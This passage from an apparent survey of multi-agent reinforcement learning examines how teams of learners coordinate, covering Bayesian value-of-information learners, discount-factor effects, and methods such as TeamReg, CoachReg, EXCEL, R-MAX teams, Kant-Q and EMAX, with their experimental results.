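Q(a, b) = E[r + γV(b′)], where V(b) is the highest Q(a, b) over the agent's own actions.

V(b′) already includes the value of information. An observation raises the value of the action that produces it if it could lead the agent to a better choice later, and otherwise adds nothing. Since γ multiplies this term, an agent with a lower γ has less reason to gather information.

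An agent's beliefs about its partner affect an action's value in two ways. The agent learns about its partner by watching how it acts, and the agent's own action may change what the partner does later. In the opt-in game, an agent that keeps playing *a* may lead its partner to expect *a* and play it too, so a learner that foresees this has a reason to keep playing *a* through a few failures.

In their experiments, however, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier used a simpler model of the partner, called fictitious play. The agent counts its partner's past actions and assumes that the partner will keep choosing actions in the same proportions. This model cannot represent a partner who responds to what the agent does, so the tested learners could not plan for that second effect.

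An agent's prior determines how quickly it comes to trust its partner. Suppose the agents know the payoffs of the opt-in game, and Agent 1 starts with a count of 1 for each of Agent 2's actions. After seeing Agent 2 play a once, Agent 1 estimates a 2/3 chance of another a, so its expected payoff from opting in and playing a is 3.3 in the next play. The expected payoff reaches 6, the same as opting out, only after three a's in a row. With starting counts of 0.1, a single a raises the estimated chance to 92% and the expected payoff to 8.3. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier used both starting counts in their experiments.

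No one can solve the equation exactly except in tiny cases, because there are too many possible beliefs. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tried two approximations.

The *lookahead learner* considers every possible outcome of the next step and works out what it would believe after each one. It assumes that its beliefs will never change after that, so in a matrix game it values the future beyond that step at r*/(1 − γ), where r* is the expected reward of the action that looks best under those beliefs.

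The *sampling learner* draws five complete games at random from its beliefs, solves each against its model of the partner, and averages the results. It then adds to each action a bonus equal to the average gain from learning that action's true value. Suppose the agent values opting out at 60 in all five sampled games, and opting in at 20, 30, 40, 40 and 120. Opting in averages 50, so an agent comparing only averages would opt out. But if the last game is the real one, the agent gains 60 by learning that. Averaged over the five games, this gives a bonus of 12 and brings opting in to 62, so the agent tries it. The bonus overstates the gain from trying an action, because one attempt never reveals the action's true value exactly.

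Chalkiadakis and Boutilier stress that a Bayesian learner may never find the best policy. A poor prior or a few unlucky observations can make it abandon an action permanently. They accept this risk because the same tendency to abandon actions keeps the learner from heavy losses.

### Results in the matrix games

Chalkiadakis tested both learners on noisy versions of the penalty and climbing games, where each joint action's reward varied around a fixed average. The climbing game had new payoffs, with 20 for the best equilibrium and 16 for the second-best. In every run, both agents used the same method. The four rival methods were optimistic Boltzmann, combined Boltzmann and FMQ from the previous section, and WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast, policy hill climbing"). WoLF-PHC is a general-purpose learner that changes its policy in small steps, or in larger ones when it is doing badly, and has no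 special mechanism for finding the best equilibrium.

The table shows how many of 30 runs ended on a best equilibrium.

| Game, penalty and γ | Lookahead | Sampling | Combined | Optimistic | FMQ | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, −20, γ = 0.95 | 22 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Climbing, −20, γ = 0.999 | 23 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 0 |
| Climbing, −100, γ = 0.95 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
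| Penalty, −20, γ = 0.75 | 21 | 21 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Penalty, −20, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 25 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Penalty, −100, γ = 0.95 | 8 | 7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The ranking is different when learners are compared by discounted reward. In all four experiments at γ = 0.95, the two Bayesian learners earned more than the four rivals, and WoLF-PHC came third. The two rankings differ most in the climbing game with a penalty of −100. The optimistic agents reached the best equilibrium in all 30 runs and the sampling learner in none, yet the sampling learner earned the most discounted reward.

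A break-even calculation explains why. At γ = 0.95, moving from the second-best equilibrium to the best gains 4 per round, which adds up to about 80 in total. With a penalty of −100, a failed attempt from the second-best equilibrium loses 116, more than the whole future gain. With a penalty of −20, a failure loses 36, so the future gain still exceeds the loss from two failures.

At γ = 0.999, the gain is about 4,000, more than a hundred times the loss from one such failure. As this suggests, the optimistic methods did better in that experiment. Both Boltzmann methods overtook the sampling learner, which had failed to settle on any policy in 10 of its 30 runs. The lookahead learner still came first. FMQ came behind even WoLF-PHC, which had settled for 16 every time, because the noisy rewards made FMQ slow to converge.

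The other exception was the penalty game at γ = 0.75, the lowest discount factor, where WoLF-PHC beat the sampling learner, although both Bayesian learners still beat the three optimistic methods. In five runs the sampling learner took heavy penalties early, and at γ = 0.75 later success could not make up for them. Chalkiadakis calls such heavy discounting almost unrealistic for most environments, since a reward five steps away counts for less than a quarter of its value. Without discounting, the sampling learner averaged 7.56 per round over 5,000 rounds in this experiment, and WoLF-PHC averaged 8.79.

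The comparison is less favorable to the Bayesian learners than the rankings suggest, because they were the only methods in the matrix games designed to weigh present losses against discounted future rewards. The three optimistic methods choose by immediate payoffs and ignore γ, and they reached a best equilibrium in the same number of runs at both discount factors in each game. So the experiments mostly show that agents that take a measure into account do better on it than agents that ignore it.

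The other is that the Bayesian learners sometimes gave up on coordination too easily. In the penalty game with a penalty of −100, they settled on the safe action in 22 and 23 of 30 runs, even though their prior was almost exactly right about the reward for each joint action. Two agents that always play the safe action earn a discounted total of 40. Two agents that choose at random between the two best actions until they match, then repeat the match, earn about 95 on average, including penalties. The Bayesian learners probably missed this strategy because each predicted its partner's actions from past choices and did not account for a match lasting.

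These results show no clear effect from raising the discount factor γ, although a higher γ should make a Bayesian learner more willing to explore. In the penalty game, raising γ from 0.75 to 0.95 increased the sampling learner's successes from 21 to 25 but reduced the lookahead learner's from 21 to 14.

### Results in games with several steps

The effect of γ is clearer in games where agents have to pass through several states. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compared the sampling learner with WoLF-PHC in two such games.

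The first is a chain of five states. If both agents play a, they move one state forward and earn nothing until they reach the last state, where they earn 10 each time they both play a. If both play b, they earn 2 and return to the start. If their actions differ, they stay where they are and earn nothing. Each agent's action has the opposite effect 10% of the time. Ignoring that noise, agents that can already coordinate should head for the last state if γ is above 0.67, so the best policy was the same at both discount factors tested. The sampling learner found it in 3 of 30 runs at γ = 0.75 and in 7 at γ = 0.99. WoLF-PHC rarely reached the last state, though it found the best policy twice at γ = 0.75. The sampling learner earned more discounted reward at both discount factors.

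The second was the opt-in game, with discounting at every step and noisy actions. At the low noise level, each action had the opposite effect 5% of the time. Agents that opted in and coordinated still mismatched sometimes, but they averaged about 8 per play, more than the 6 from opting out. Chalkiadakis ran 30 trials of 5,000 steps at each of three discount factors, and the sampling learner earned more discounted reward than WoLF-PHC at all three.

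| γ per step | Runs ending on opting in: sampling learner | Runs ending on opting in: WoLF-PHC | Total reward: sampling learner | Total reward: WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 11,508 | 8,912 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 17 | 11,819 | 9,217 |
| 0.99 | 18 | 1 | 12,116 | 9,108 |

WoLF-PHC's totals are low even where it often learned to opt in. A pair that always opted out would have earned around 9,500 over the roughly 1,667 plays in 5,000 steps, even if it never learned to match. The WoLF-PHC agents therefore earned less over the whole trial by learning to coordinate than they would have by always opting out. The sampling learner earned about 2,000 or more above that baseline.

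Opting out may have been the right choice in the runs that ended on it. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.75 per step amount to 0.13 and 0.42 per play, well below the break-even point, so a team with either discount factor is right to take the 6 until it has learned to match. At γ = 0.5, rewards after the first few plays also add almost nothing to the discounted score, so the policy the agents have at the end of the trial barely affects it.

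At the medium noise level, each action had the opposite effect 11.3% of the time, so agents that coordinated matched in only 80% of plays. They averaged exactly 6, the same as opting out, so learning to match brought no lasting benefit. WoLF-PHC always ended up opting out and earned between 8,300 and 8,600 in total. The sampling learner was opting in at the end of 9 to 13 runs, depending on the discount factor. It always earned about 10,000, which is what either policy would have earned from the first step, so it lost almost no reward while learning.

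These gains required more computation. The sampling learner needed about 0.15 milliseconds to choose an action in the multi-state games, 8 times as long as WoLF-PHC in the chain and 24 times as long in the opt-in game. In the matrix games, the lookahead learner took up to 25 times as long as the sampling learner, though still only half a millisecond.

### Sharing the work among more agents

*Decentralized Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Online Agent Collaboration* (Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2012) keeps the number of joint actions manageable in a larger team by splitting the problem into regions that each involve only a few agents. The agents hold separate beliefs for each region and calculate the value of information for that region's joint actions. They then exchange messages with their neighbors to find the joint action with the highest total of expected reward and value of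 information across all regions.

The test simulated six drones patrolling a road divided into five regions. When a vehicle appears in a region, the drones on either side must patrol that region at the same time to observe the vehicle. Three observations earn a reward of 30. A region loses 1 for each active drone and nothing for drones on the ground. The whole problem has 4,860 combinations of states and actions, but no single region has more than 108. An easier version had three regions and required four observations for each reward.

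This is much like the opt-in game, with staying on the ground as the safe fallback. The rival method also divided the problem into regions, but explored by acting at random 20% of the time. It quickly learned that keeping drones idle carried no penalty, which put it ahead at the start. In the five-region version, it failed to learn joint observation at all within 4,000 steps. The Bayesian drones lost more at first because they tried joint patrols, but they learned to work together far sooner and finished with higher total rewards.

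When Teacy and colleagues widened the range of plausible rewards in the drones' prior, the drones gave higher value estimates to untried actions and explored more. This noticeably affected their total reward, especially in a simpler variant that learned action values directly, without a model of the environment.

The simpler variant uses a corrected version of a formula for the value of information that Dearden, Friedman and Russell published in the 1990s. Teacy and colleagues showed that the original formula could give negative values, which are impossible here by definition, and derived the correct one. In their experiments, the simpler variant took 0.2 seconds to choose an action and the full method took 11 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the rival. They argue that the extra time is worthwhile on real drones, where each experiment costs money and may cause damage.

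### What γ does inside an ordinary learner

For a Bayesian learner, γ is part of the problem statement, as in the Mars rover example. Most learners also use γ as an algorithm setting, which affects what they learn and how fast. A researcher can train agents with one discount factor and judge them by another, or by their total undiscounted reward.

A higher discount factor gives agents more reason to coordinate, but WoLF-PHC learned to coordinate less often with one in the opt-in game. At γ = 0.99 per step, where coordination is well worth learning, it learned to opt in only once in 30 runs, compared with 17 times at γ = 0.75. Chalkiadakis suggests that the lower discount factor helped the agents become confident in the policy earlier.

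*DSDF* (Perepu and Dey, 2021) uses γ purely as a tuning parameter. It considers teams of robots, some of which have worn out and no longer carry out their policy's actions exactly. Plans that depend on what a faulty robot will do many steps from now are likely to fail, so the method gives unreliable robots a low discount factor and reliable ones a high one. The unreliable robots end up with short-term tasks and the others with tasks that need longer planning. The team shares one reward, and lowering γ for some robots doesn't change how much the team's owner cares about the future.

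*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) studies how γ affects where ordinary learners end up. To remove the effects of chance, it assumes that the agents interact infinitely many times before each change of policy. The main example is a two-state prisoner's dilemma. In both states, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both cooperate, each gets 3 in the first state and 4 in the second. If both defect, each gets 2 in the first state and 1 in the second. The state changes with 90% probability when the agents choose different actions and 10% probability when they choose the same one.

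With these payoffs, the agents do best if they coordinate by taking turns. One defects and the other cooperates in the first state, and they swap roles in the second. Each then averages 5 per step, more than if both always cooperated.

Barfuss and colleagues found a critical discount factor for Q-learning and for SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. Both agents always defect below the critical value and learn to take turns above it. At low discount factors, the agents give little weight to how their actions change the state, so they behave as they would in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

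But this held for only one of the two starting points that Barfuss and colleagues compared, in which the agents leaned slightly toward taking turns, with probabilities of 51% and 49%. When both agents started with exactly even probabilities, there was no critical discount factor, and they never came close to taking turns. The break-even point in the opt-in calculation depends only on payoffs and odds, but these learners needed a small initial bias toward one of the two ways of sharing out the roles, as well as patience.

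Even with the favorable start, more patience did not always help. As γ approached 1, the Q-learning and SARSA agents became less likely to cooperate when it was their turn. The update that Barfuss and colleagues derived for each action suggests why:

change ∝ (1 − γ) × expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state − (1/β) × log X

Here X is the current probability of the action, and β sets how strongly the agent favors actions with high values. The last term pulls the agent back toward choosing all its actions equally often. As γ nears 1, the first term shrinks toward zero, and the values of the two states become almost equal because both approach the same long-run average. The differences between actions then fade, but the pull toward random behavior does not weaken. If this is the reason, the agents' preferences became too weak to guide their choices, and the agents did not come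 to prefer defection.

A third method, actor-critic learning, lacks the last term. When γ was high enough, its agents learned to cooperate with certainty whenever it was their turn. One agent started cooperating at a slightly lower γ than the other.

Barfuss and colleagues also tested a two-state dilemma in which the agents do best if both cooperate. This time the agents started from even probabilities, with β fifty times higher. SARSA agents that played either state's game by itself learned to defect at every discount factor. In the full game, they learned to cooperate if γ was high enough, and the other two methods gave similar results.

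The number of trials needed is another obstacle. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, had two independent Q-learners compete for a large and a small reward, and neither got anything if both went for the same one. When the agents had to commit to a choice at the start of each round, they could reliably learn to take turns, but only with γ above 0.995, a low learning rate and more than 100,000 rounds, compared with about 25 rounds for people playing the same game.

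When the agents could change direction on the way to the reward, turn-taking disappeared at γ = 0.99, and agents often kept switching direction without settling on one. Changing the rewards worked better than changing γ. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla reduced an agent's reward whenever it had recently earned less than its partner, and at γ = 0.9 the agents learned to take turns in both versions within 10,000 rounds.

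## Learners restricted to coordinated actions

Agents lose reward while learning to coordinate in the opt-in game because random choices match only half the time. With a penalty of 10, agents that matched on more than 80% of first attempts would earn more by opting in than by taking the 6, even in a single play, so they should opt in at any discount factor. Several methods are designed to raise the chance of matching by limiting or steering the joint actions a team tries.

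### Two wheels that must agree

*Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a two-wheeled vehicle on a chain of positions with an exit at one end. A separate learner controls each wheel and chooses left or right at every step. The vehicle moves only if both choose the same direction, and each agent loses 1 per step until the vehicle reaches the exit. Standing still carries the same penalty as moving, so there is no safe fallback, and learning to agree is worthwhile at any discount factor above zero.

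Both agents are independent Q-learners that store their values in tables. Roy and colleagues compared the plain version with one that has a fixed module between the agents' choices and the wheels. Agent 1 still picks left or right, but Agent 2 now picks "agree" or "disagree", and the module sets the second wheel to match:

a₂′ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here a₁ is 0 for right and 1 for left, a₂ is 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", and a₂′ is the direction of the second wheel. All four joint actions remain available:

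| Agent 1 picks | Agent 2 picks | Wheels | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | agree | right, right | moves right |
| right | disagree | right, left | stays |
| left | agree | left, left | moves left |
| left | disagree | left, right | stays |

The module makes outcomes less random for Agent 2. In the plain version, if Agent 1 acts at random, either of Agent 2's actions moves the vehicle half the time. With the module, "disagree" never moves it and "agree" always does, although the direction still depends on Agent 1. Roy and colleagues argue that Agent 2's Q-values therefore fluctuate less between updates. Once Agent 2 has learned to agree, Agent 1 can steer as if it were alone.

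Roy and colleagues describe learning with the module as "remarkably faster" and show the gain in learning curves averaged over 20 runs, but they don't give a speedup factor. They tested the agents' greedy policy after every episode, so the curves leave out losses from exploration. The module can't reduce losses at the very start, because two agents that choose at random produce all four joint actions equally often with or without it.

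The advantage comes once Agent 2 begins to agree more often, because Agent 1 can then try both directions at random while the wheels still match. Two agents choosing independently cannot do this. If each wheel turns left half the time, the wheels clash half the time. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves more generally that a design that lets agents' choices depend on one another can represent joint policies that independently chosen actions cannot.

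The module needs Agent 1's choice as input before it sets the second wheel, so two separate robots would need a fast link at every step to use it.

### Learning to be predictable

A programmer can write the two-wheel module because the right rule is obvious. For tasks without an obvious rule, Roy and colleagues added two kinds of coordination training to MADDPG, a standard method for deep networks. In MADDPG, each agent acts on its own observations, but during training a second network, the critic, evaluates its actions using the observations and actions of all the agents.

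The first addition, TeamReg, rewards predictability. Each agent's network also predicts its teammates' actions, and training maximises

usual return + λ₁ × (how well the agent predicts its teammates) + λ₂ × (how well its teammates predict the agent)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much prediction counts compared with the task. A high λ₂ pushes an agent toward actions its teammates expect.

CoachReg instead synchronizes the agents' behavior. At every step, each agent chooses one of four sub-policies, each of which uses a different quarter of the units in the first hidden layer of the agent's network. During training, an extra network, the coach, receives all the agents' observations and chooses one sub-policy for the whole team. Roy and colleagues trained the coach to make choices that earn high returns and that the agents can predict. They trained the agents to make the same choice from their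 own observations, so that the agents would not need the coach after training.

The tests used four simulated tasks with sparse rewards:

- *Spread*: three agents cover three landmarks without colliding.
- *Bounce*: two agents joined by a spring position themselves so that a falling ball bounces off the spring toward a target.
- *Compromise*: two agents joined by a spring each earn 10 for reaching their own landmark, which then moves.
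- *Chase*: two predators trap a faster prey against a wall or in a corner.

Roy and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each method and task, then trained with the best one ten times for 30,000 episodes. The table gives the average final return.

| Task | MADDPG | MADDPG, one shared network | Sub-policies without a coach | TeamReg | CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 159 | 47 | 221 | 216 | 210 |
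| Bounce | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Compromise | 18.1 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 8.8 | 31.1 |
| Chase | 834 | 980 | 722 | 917 | 949 |

CoachReg did best overall. In Spread, however, agents with unsynchronised sub-policies did at least as well, so synchronisation doesn't explain CoachReg's gain there. In Chase, neither addition clearly helped. CoachReg agents mostly used a single sub-policy in that task, so the coach had little to synchronise.

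Plain MADDPG almost never did significantly better than agents trained separately, without a shared view of the game. Its critic receives every agent's observations and actions, but it can learn that a joint action is good only after the agents have tried it by chance.

TeamReg did worst in Compromise, the only task where the agents had separate rewards. Early in training, one agent often learned to drag the other around and collect all the rewards. The dragged agent sometimes landed on its own landmark by chance, learned that it gave a reward and began to resist. By then the dominant agent had learned to make no concessions, and the average return fell midway through training. Every case of extreme dominance occurred at a high λ₂, which is unsurprising, since being predictable to a rival is a disadvantage.

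Two harder tests gave mixed results. In a simulated football drill against a defender and a goalkeeper, CoachReg averaged a return of 0.088, while the other methods averaged 0.006 or less. Even the CoachReg team therefore rarely scored. In Spread with six agents instead of three, both additions kept an advantage, but no method solved the task.

### Keeping to actions that could be best

An agent can also narrow down its own choices without a module or a coach. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Explicitly Coordinated Policy Iteration*, designed an independent learner, EXCEL, that keeps trying actions that could belong to an optimal joint action. Hysteretic and lenient learners blend optimism and averaging into one value per action. EXCEL stores two: an optimistic value, which normally only rises, and an ordinary average. It uses them as follows:

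1. When it isn't exploring at random, the agent finds the actions with the highest optimistic value and takes whichever of them has the highest average.
2. After each step, it moves optimistic values part of the way toward the averages. The size of this correction starts at zero and grows whenever no action has both the highest optimistic value and the highest average, which may mean that a lucky reward has inflated an optimistic value.

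In the penalty game, the optimistic values rule out the safe action b, so the agent chooses between a and c by comparing their averages, which are higher for the action its partner has been matching. But a partner that is still experimenting can lower the averages of a and c below that of b, and the agent can't distinguish this effect from randomness in the rewards. Hu and colleagues start the correction at zero to give the agent time to learn its values first.

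The main experiments used games with two to five agents and up to 20 actions per agent. The team earns the top reward if all agents choose the same action, and between half and nearly all of it if they don't. The difficulty is therefore settling on one of up to 20 equally good conventions, with no heavy penalty for failing. Hu and colleagues trained each method in 20,000 runs per game, of 10,000 rounds each. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agents learned an optimal joint action in the games with 20 actions.

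| Method | 3 agents | 3 agents, noisy rewards | 5 agents | 5 agents, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXCEL | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 96.0 | 79.3 | 54.7 | 20.5 |
| FMQ, corrected version | 99.9 | 54.0 | 97.1 | 17.7 |
| Revised lenient learning | 35.3 | 81.1 | 9.5 | 18.2 |

EXCEL's learning curves also rose faster than the others, but they came from test rounds without exploration. In the training rounds, each EXCEL agent's exploration rate fell gradually from 100% to 10% and averaged about 39%.

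Hu and colleagues plotted the total reward from every episode in a grid world where two to four agents had to gather at one of four goals. This measure is closer to learning-phase performance. Moves failed 20% of the time and rewards were noisy, but EXCEL earned the most and ended close to the optimum. EXCEL's three deep-learning versions were less consistent. One beat all rivals with three, four and five agents, but the other two failed to beat a hysteretic deep learner with five agents.

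### Exploring as a single learner

If all agents receive the same reward, they can avoid clashing altogether by running identical copies of one learner. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, do this with R-MAX, an algorithm for a single agent that builds a model of its environment:

1. At the start, the model assumes that every untested action in every state earns the highest possible reward.
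2. The learner calculates the best plan under this model and follows it. Untested actions look attractive, so the plan leads the learner to try them.
3. After enough tries of an action in a state, the learner replaces the optimistic assumption with what it has observed.

R-MAX never acts at random. If two plans are equally good, it takes whichever comes first in a fixed order, so two copies with the same history always make the same choice.

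Each agent in a team runs its own copy of the algorithm and treats joint actions as the single learner's actions. The agents only need to number themselves and know how many actions each has. If the algorithm selects (3, 4), Agent 1 takes its third action and Agent 2 takes its fourth. Agent 1 doesn't need to know what Agent 2's fourth action is. Both agents see the same state and receive the same reward, so their models stay identical without exchanging messages.

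In the climbing game, such a team would try each of the nine joint actions once, assuming that rewards are fixed and that the agents don't know 11 is the maximum. Its rewards over those nine rounds total −31, including two penalties of −30, and it then earns 11 in every round. Two agents that always played c would earn 45 over the same nine rounds, but the exploring team would overtake them in round 22. If the agents work through the payoff table row by row, exploring gives the higher discounted total when the discount factor γ is above about 0.945.

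Brafman and Tennenholtz also describe a cruder method for games with a single state, in which the agents first play at random and then repeat the joint action that first earned the best reward. They suggest 27 random rounds when each agent has three actions. In the climbing game, the agents would lose about 93 on average over those rounds, three times as much as in the orderly search, and would still have a 4% chance of never trying the best joint action.

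Their guarantee for games with many states covers the reward from the first step onward, including exploration. With probability at least 1 − δ, after enough steps the team's average reward is at least

(1 − η)(v − 2ε)

where v is the best average the team could achieve, and δ, η and ε are tolerances chosen in advance. The number of steps needed is polynomial in 1/δ, 1/η, 1/ε, the size of the game and the mixing time, which is how long the best policy takes to get close to its long-run average.

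The agents don't have to observe one another's actions. However, the guarantee assumes that:

- all agents recognise the current state and receive the same reward
- they know how many agents there are, the highest possible reward and an upper limit on the number of actions each agent has
- they all run the same algorithm
- every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent.

Agents without an agreed order can create one. If they can see one another's actions, each picks an action at random, and the agent that picked the lower-numbered action goes first. If they can't, each guesses an order and runs R-MAX for a while. They repeat this several times, then adopt the order under which they earned the most reward. Two agents guess the same order half the time, but a match is much less likely among five agents, which have 120 possible orders.

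A polynomial bound can still be far too large to be useful. In a game with 10 states, a mixing time of 10, a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires the team to try each joint action in each state at least 64 billion times before it relies on its estimates. Brafman and Tennenholtz left open whether the general version would be efficient in practice. An agent that discounts the future would also gain little from a guarantee that takes effect so late.

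Coordination becomes harder if each agent's reward also contains its own random noise. The agents' estimates then diverge, and agents that can't see one another's actions can't realign them. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (2026) handles this case by using only the round number to determine when the agents explore and which joint action they try. *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* (2026) similarly has the agents work through all joint actions on a timetable agreed beforehand. The agents stay coordinated, but they keep trying joint actions that have already performed badly. It is an open question whether any safe timetable can do better without communication.

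### What a hard restriction can rule out

The two-wheel module and the R-MAX team can still reach every joint action, whereas a hard restriction permanently removes some joint actions or policies, however much reward they would bring.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) strictly limits what agents learn in order to make large groups cooperate. The method applies to symmetric games, where all agents have the same options and their payoffs don't depend on which agent is which. Each agent learns values only for joint actions in which everyone does the same thing, and updates them only when all the agents' actions match. To ensure a match, the agents agree on a random seed before training, so they all draw the same sequence of random actions without exchanging messages during play.

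The main test was a simulated fishery with eight possible catch sizes. If five agents each explored half the time without a shared seed, they would update the value of a catch size that none of them currently prefers about once per million visits to a state, compared with once in eight visits with the seed. In the learning curves, the error in the agents' values fell at similar rates with 5 and 200 agents when they shared a seed, and barely fell when they explored separately.

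After a million training steps, agents trained with a shared seed kept the fishery going for all 12 months of the test and caught 120 tons each, whether there were 5 or 200 of them. Agents that had explored separately caught 50 tons each in the group of 5 and 20 tons each in the group of 200. Ordinary independent Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month. The comparison favors the new method somewhat, because none of the other learners had a shared seed.

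These results describe final performance. During training, the agents with a shared seed act at random at every step, and half of the catch sizes would empty a full lake if everyone chose them. Unlike a real fishery, the simulation can restart with a new lake.

The restriction works here because the best outcome has everyone doing the same thing. In the two-state prisoner's dilemma that Barfuss and colleagues studied, agents that take turns average a reward of 5 per step, but agents that always act alike can average at most 3.5. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that their agents cannot detect a participant who follows different rules. If one agent always defects, the others never see everyone cooperate, so they learn nothing about cooperation.

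In many deep-learning teams, all agents run copies of one network to save training time, which imposes a similar restriction. In the XOR game, two agents earn a reward of 1 only if they choose different actions. If they see the same input and run the same deterministic policy, they always choose the same action and earn nothing. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no shared policy can solve this game, while agents with separate policies can learn the optimum.

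The loss can grow quickly with the size of the team. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a game in which the first half of the team must choose one action and the second half the other. With separate policies, the team can succeed every time. The best shared policy has each agent choose either action with probability 1/2, so n agents succeed with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 512 for ten agents.

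Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, used random numbers to break the symmetry between agents that share a network. At every step, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it. Each agent's network ignores teammates with lower numbers, so identical networks can produce different actions. These agents succeeded in every round of the XOR game, while deterministic methods succeeded in about half. However, in a game with three actions, agents trained as a pair failed when a third agent joined.

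In experiments by Roy and colleagues, sharing a network gave the best score in Chase, where the predators do best by moving symmetrically, and the worst in Spread and Bounce.

### Restrictions that the reward can override

A soft restriction, such as TeamReg, makes some joint actions more likely during learning without forbidding the rest. In Spread, agents trained with TeamReg became less predictable to one another after about 8,000 episodes, as they began to master the task, because the task reward had started to outweigh the reward for predictability. But a soft restriction that is strong early on can still steer a team into a poor policy, as happened in Compromise.

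Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed one that fades by itself. In their method, EMAX, each agent trains five value networks and explores by choosing the action with the highest

average estimate + β × (spread of the five estimates)

where β sets the strength of the bonus. If an action's result depends on what teammates do, its rewards vary and the five networks tend to disagree. The bonus therefore draws agents toward situations where they need one another. Once they coordinate reliably, the rewards stop varying, the networks agree and the bonus shrinks.

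The learning curves in a food-collecting task fit this account. Agents using EMAX stayed closer to food and tried to pick it up more often when they needed a partner's help. The networks' value estimates differed most for picking up food while the agents succeeded only some of the time. In the most successful version, these differences then shrank to about the same size as for other actions.

Schäfer and colleagues added EMAX to three existing methods and tested them on 21 tasks with a common reward. Final returns rose by 60% for independent deep Q-learners, and by 47% and 538% for two value-decomposition methods. The 538% gain is partly due to a low baseline, because that method received no reward on several tasks without EMAX. It also failed to learn the warehouse tasks with or without EMAX. Training several networks takes more computation, and using eight sometimes gave worse results than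 using five.

These returns come from tests without the exploration bonus. In the penalty game, a bonus for variable results would favor the risky actions a and c over b, and trying joint actions more often can reduce the reward agents earn while learning.

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) try to limit how much exploration harms task performance. Their agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but the bonus affects learning only when the team's task performance isn't suffering. For each step, the method calculates two numbers: how much better the joint action is for the task than the team's previous policy, and how far the agent's exploration exceeds a target. The update uses the smaller number, so more novelty can't make up for doing worse at the task. The target moves toward the highest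 level of exploration among recent episodes whose reward exceeded the team's running standard.

In tests on simulated robot and combat tasks, this method reached higher returns than the competing methods. Fixing the target at zero suppressed exploration, and fixing it at a high level disrupted coordination. Adding the bonus directly to the task reward worked only when its weight was carefully tuned. In a task where two groups of four robots had to pass through a narrow corridor from opposite ends, a weight of 0.1 worked well, while 0.02 and 1 did worse.

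The protection is approximate, since the method estimates task performance from samples. The method also allows short-term losses. Robots that headed straight for their goals collided and got stuck at the corridor entrance. With the new method, some robots took a detour, which lowered their task reward for a few steps but let the others through.

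## When more joint action lowers the reward earned during learning

Restricting a team to coordinated actions can speed up its learning, but letting more agents change their actions together can reduce the reward the team earns while it explores. Taylor, Jain, Jin, Yokoo and Tambe found this in 2010 in simulated teams of mobile robots, even though they did not count communication or computation against the team. They called this loss the team uncertainty penalty.

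### Exploring on a graph

The robots carry wireless antennas, and each robot needs a strong signal with a fixed set of neighbors. Even a short move changes a robot's signal strengths unpredictably, so it can only find out whether a position is good by going there.

In the general version of the problem, the agents are the nodes of a graph. Each link has a table of rewards, with one entry for every pair of positions that the two agents could take. The agents know how rewards are distributed, but they discover an entry only by taking those two positions at the same time. They have a fixed number of rounds, too few to try every combination, and their score is the accumulated reward:

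R = Σ (over rounds) Σ (over links) reward of that link in that round

Rewards are not discounted, but the deadline has a similar effect because a good position found late yields reward for only a few rounds.

The level of teamwork, k, is the largest number of agents that may change position together as a group. Taylor, Jain and colleagues, in *Two Decades of Multiagent Teamwork Research*, describe how a round works. With k = 1:

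1. Each agent estimates how much its own links would gain if it moved, and sends this bid to its neighbors.
2. An agent moves if its bid is higher than all of its neighbors' bids.

With k = 2, each agent first offers to move jointly with the neighbor with which it expects the largest combined gain. Agents accept their best offer, and the pair then bids as a unit. An agent whose offer fails bids alone, as before.

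Taylor and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the gain from a new position:

- *SE-Optimistic* assumes that every link will have the highest possible reward, so agents explore in almost every round.
- *SE-Mean* assumes an average reward on every link, so agents stop once they are doing at least that well.
- *BE-Rebid* calculates the expected reward over the remaining rounds, taking into account that the agent can return to its best earlier position.
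- *BE-Stay* makes the same calculation without the option of returning, so agents explore less.

### Where pairs earned less

The simulations used chains, complete graphs (in which every agent is linked to every other) and random graphs with about a third or two-thirds of the possible links. Pairs earned more in most cases, except under the two bolder rules, SE-Optimistic and BE-Rebid, on sparse graphs. On chains, both rules earned clearly less with k = 2 than with k = 1. The shape of the graph still mattered most when Taylor and colleagues varied the numbers of agents and rounds.

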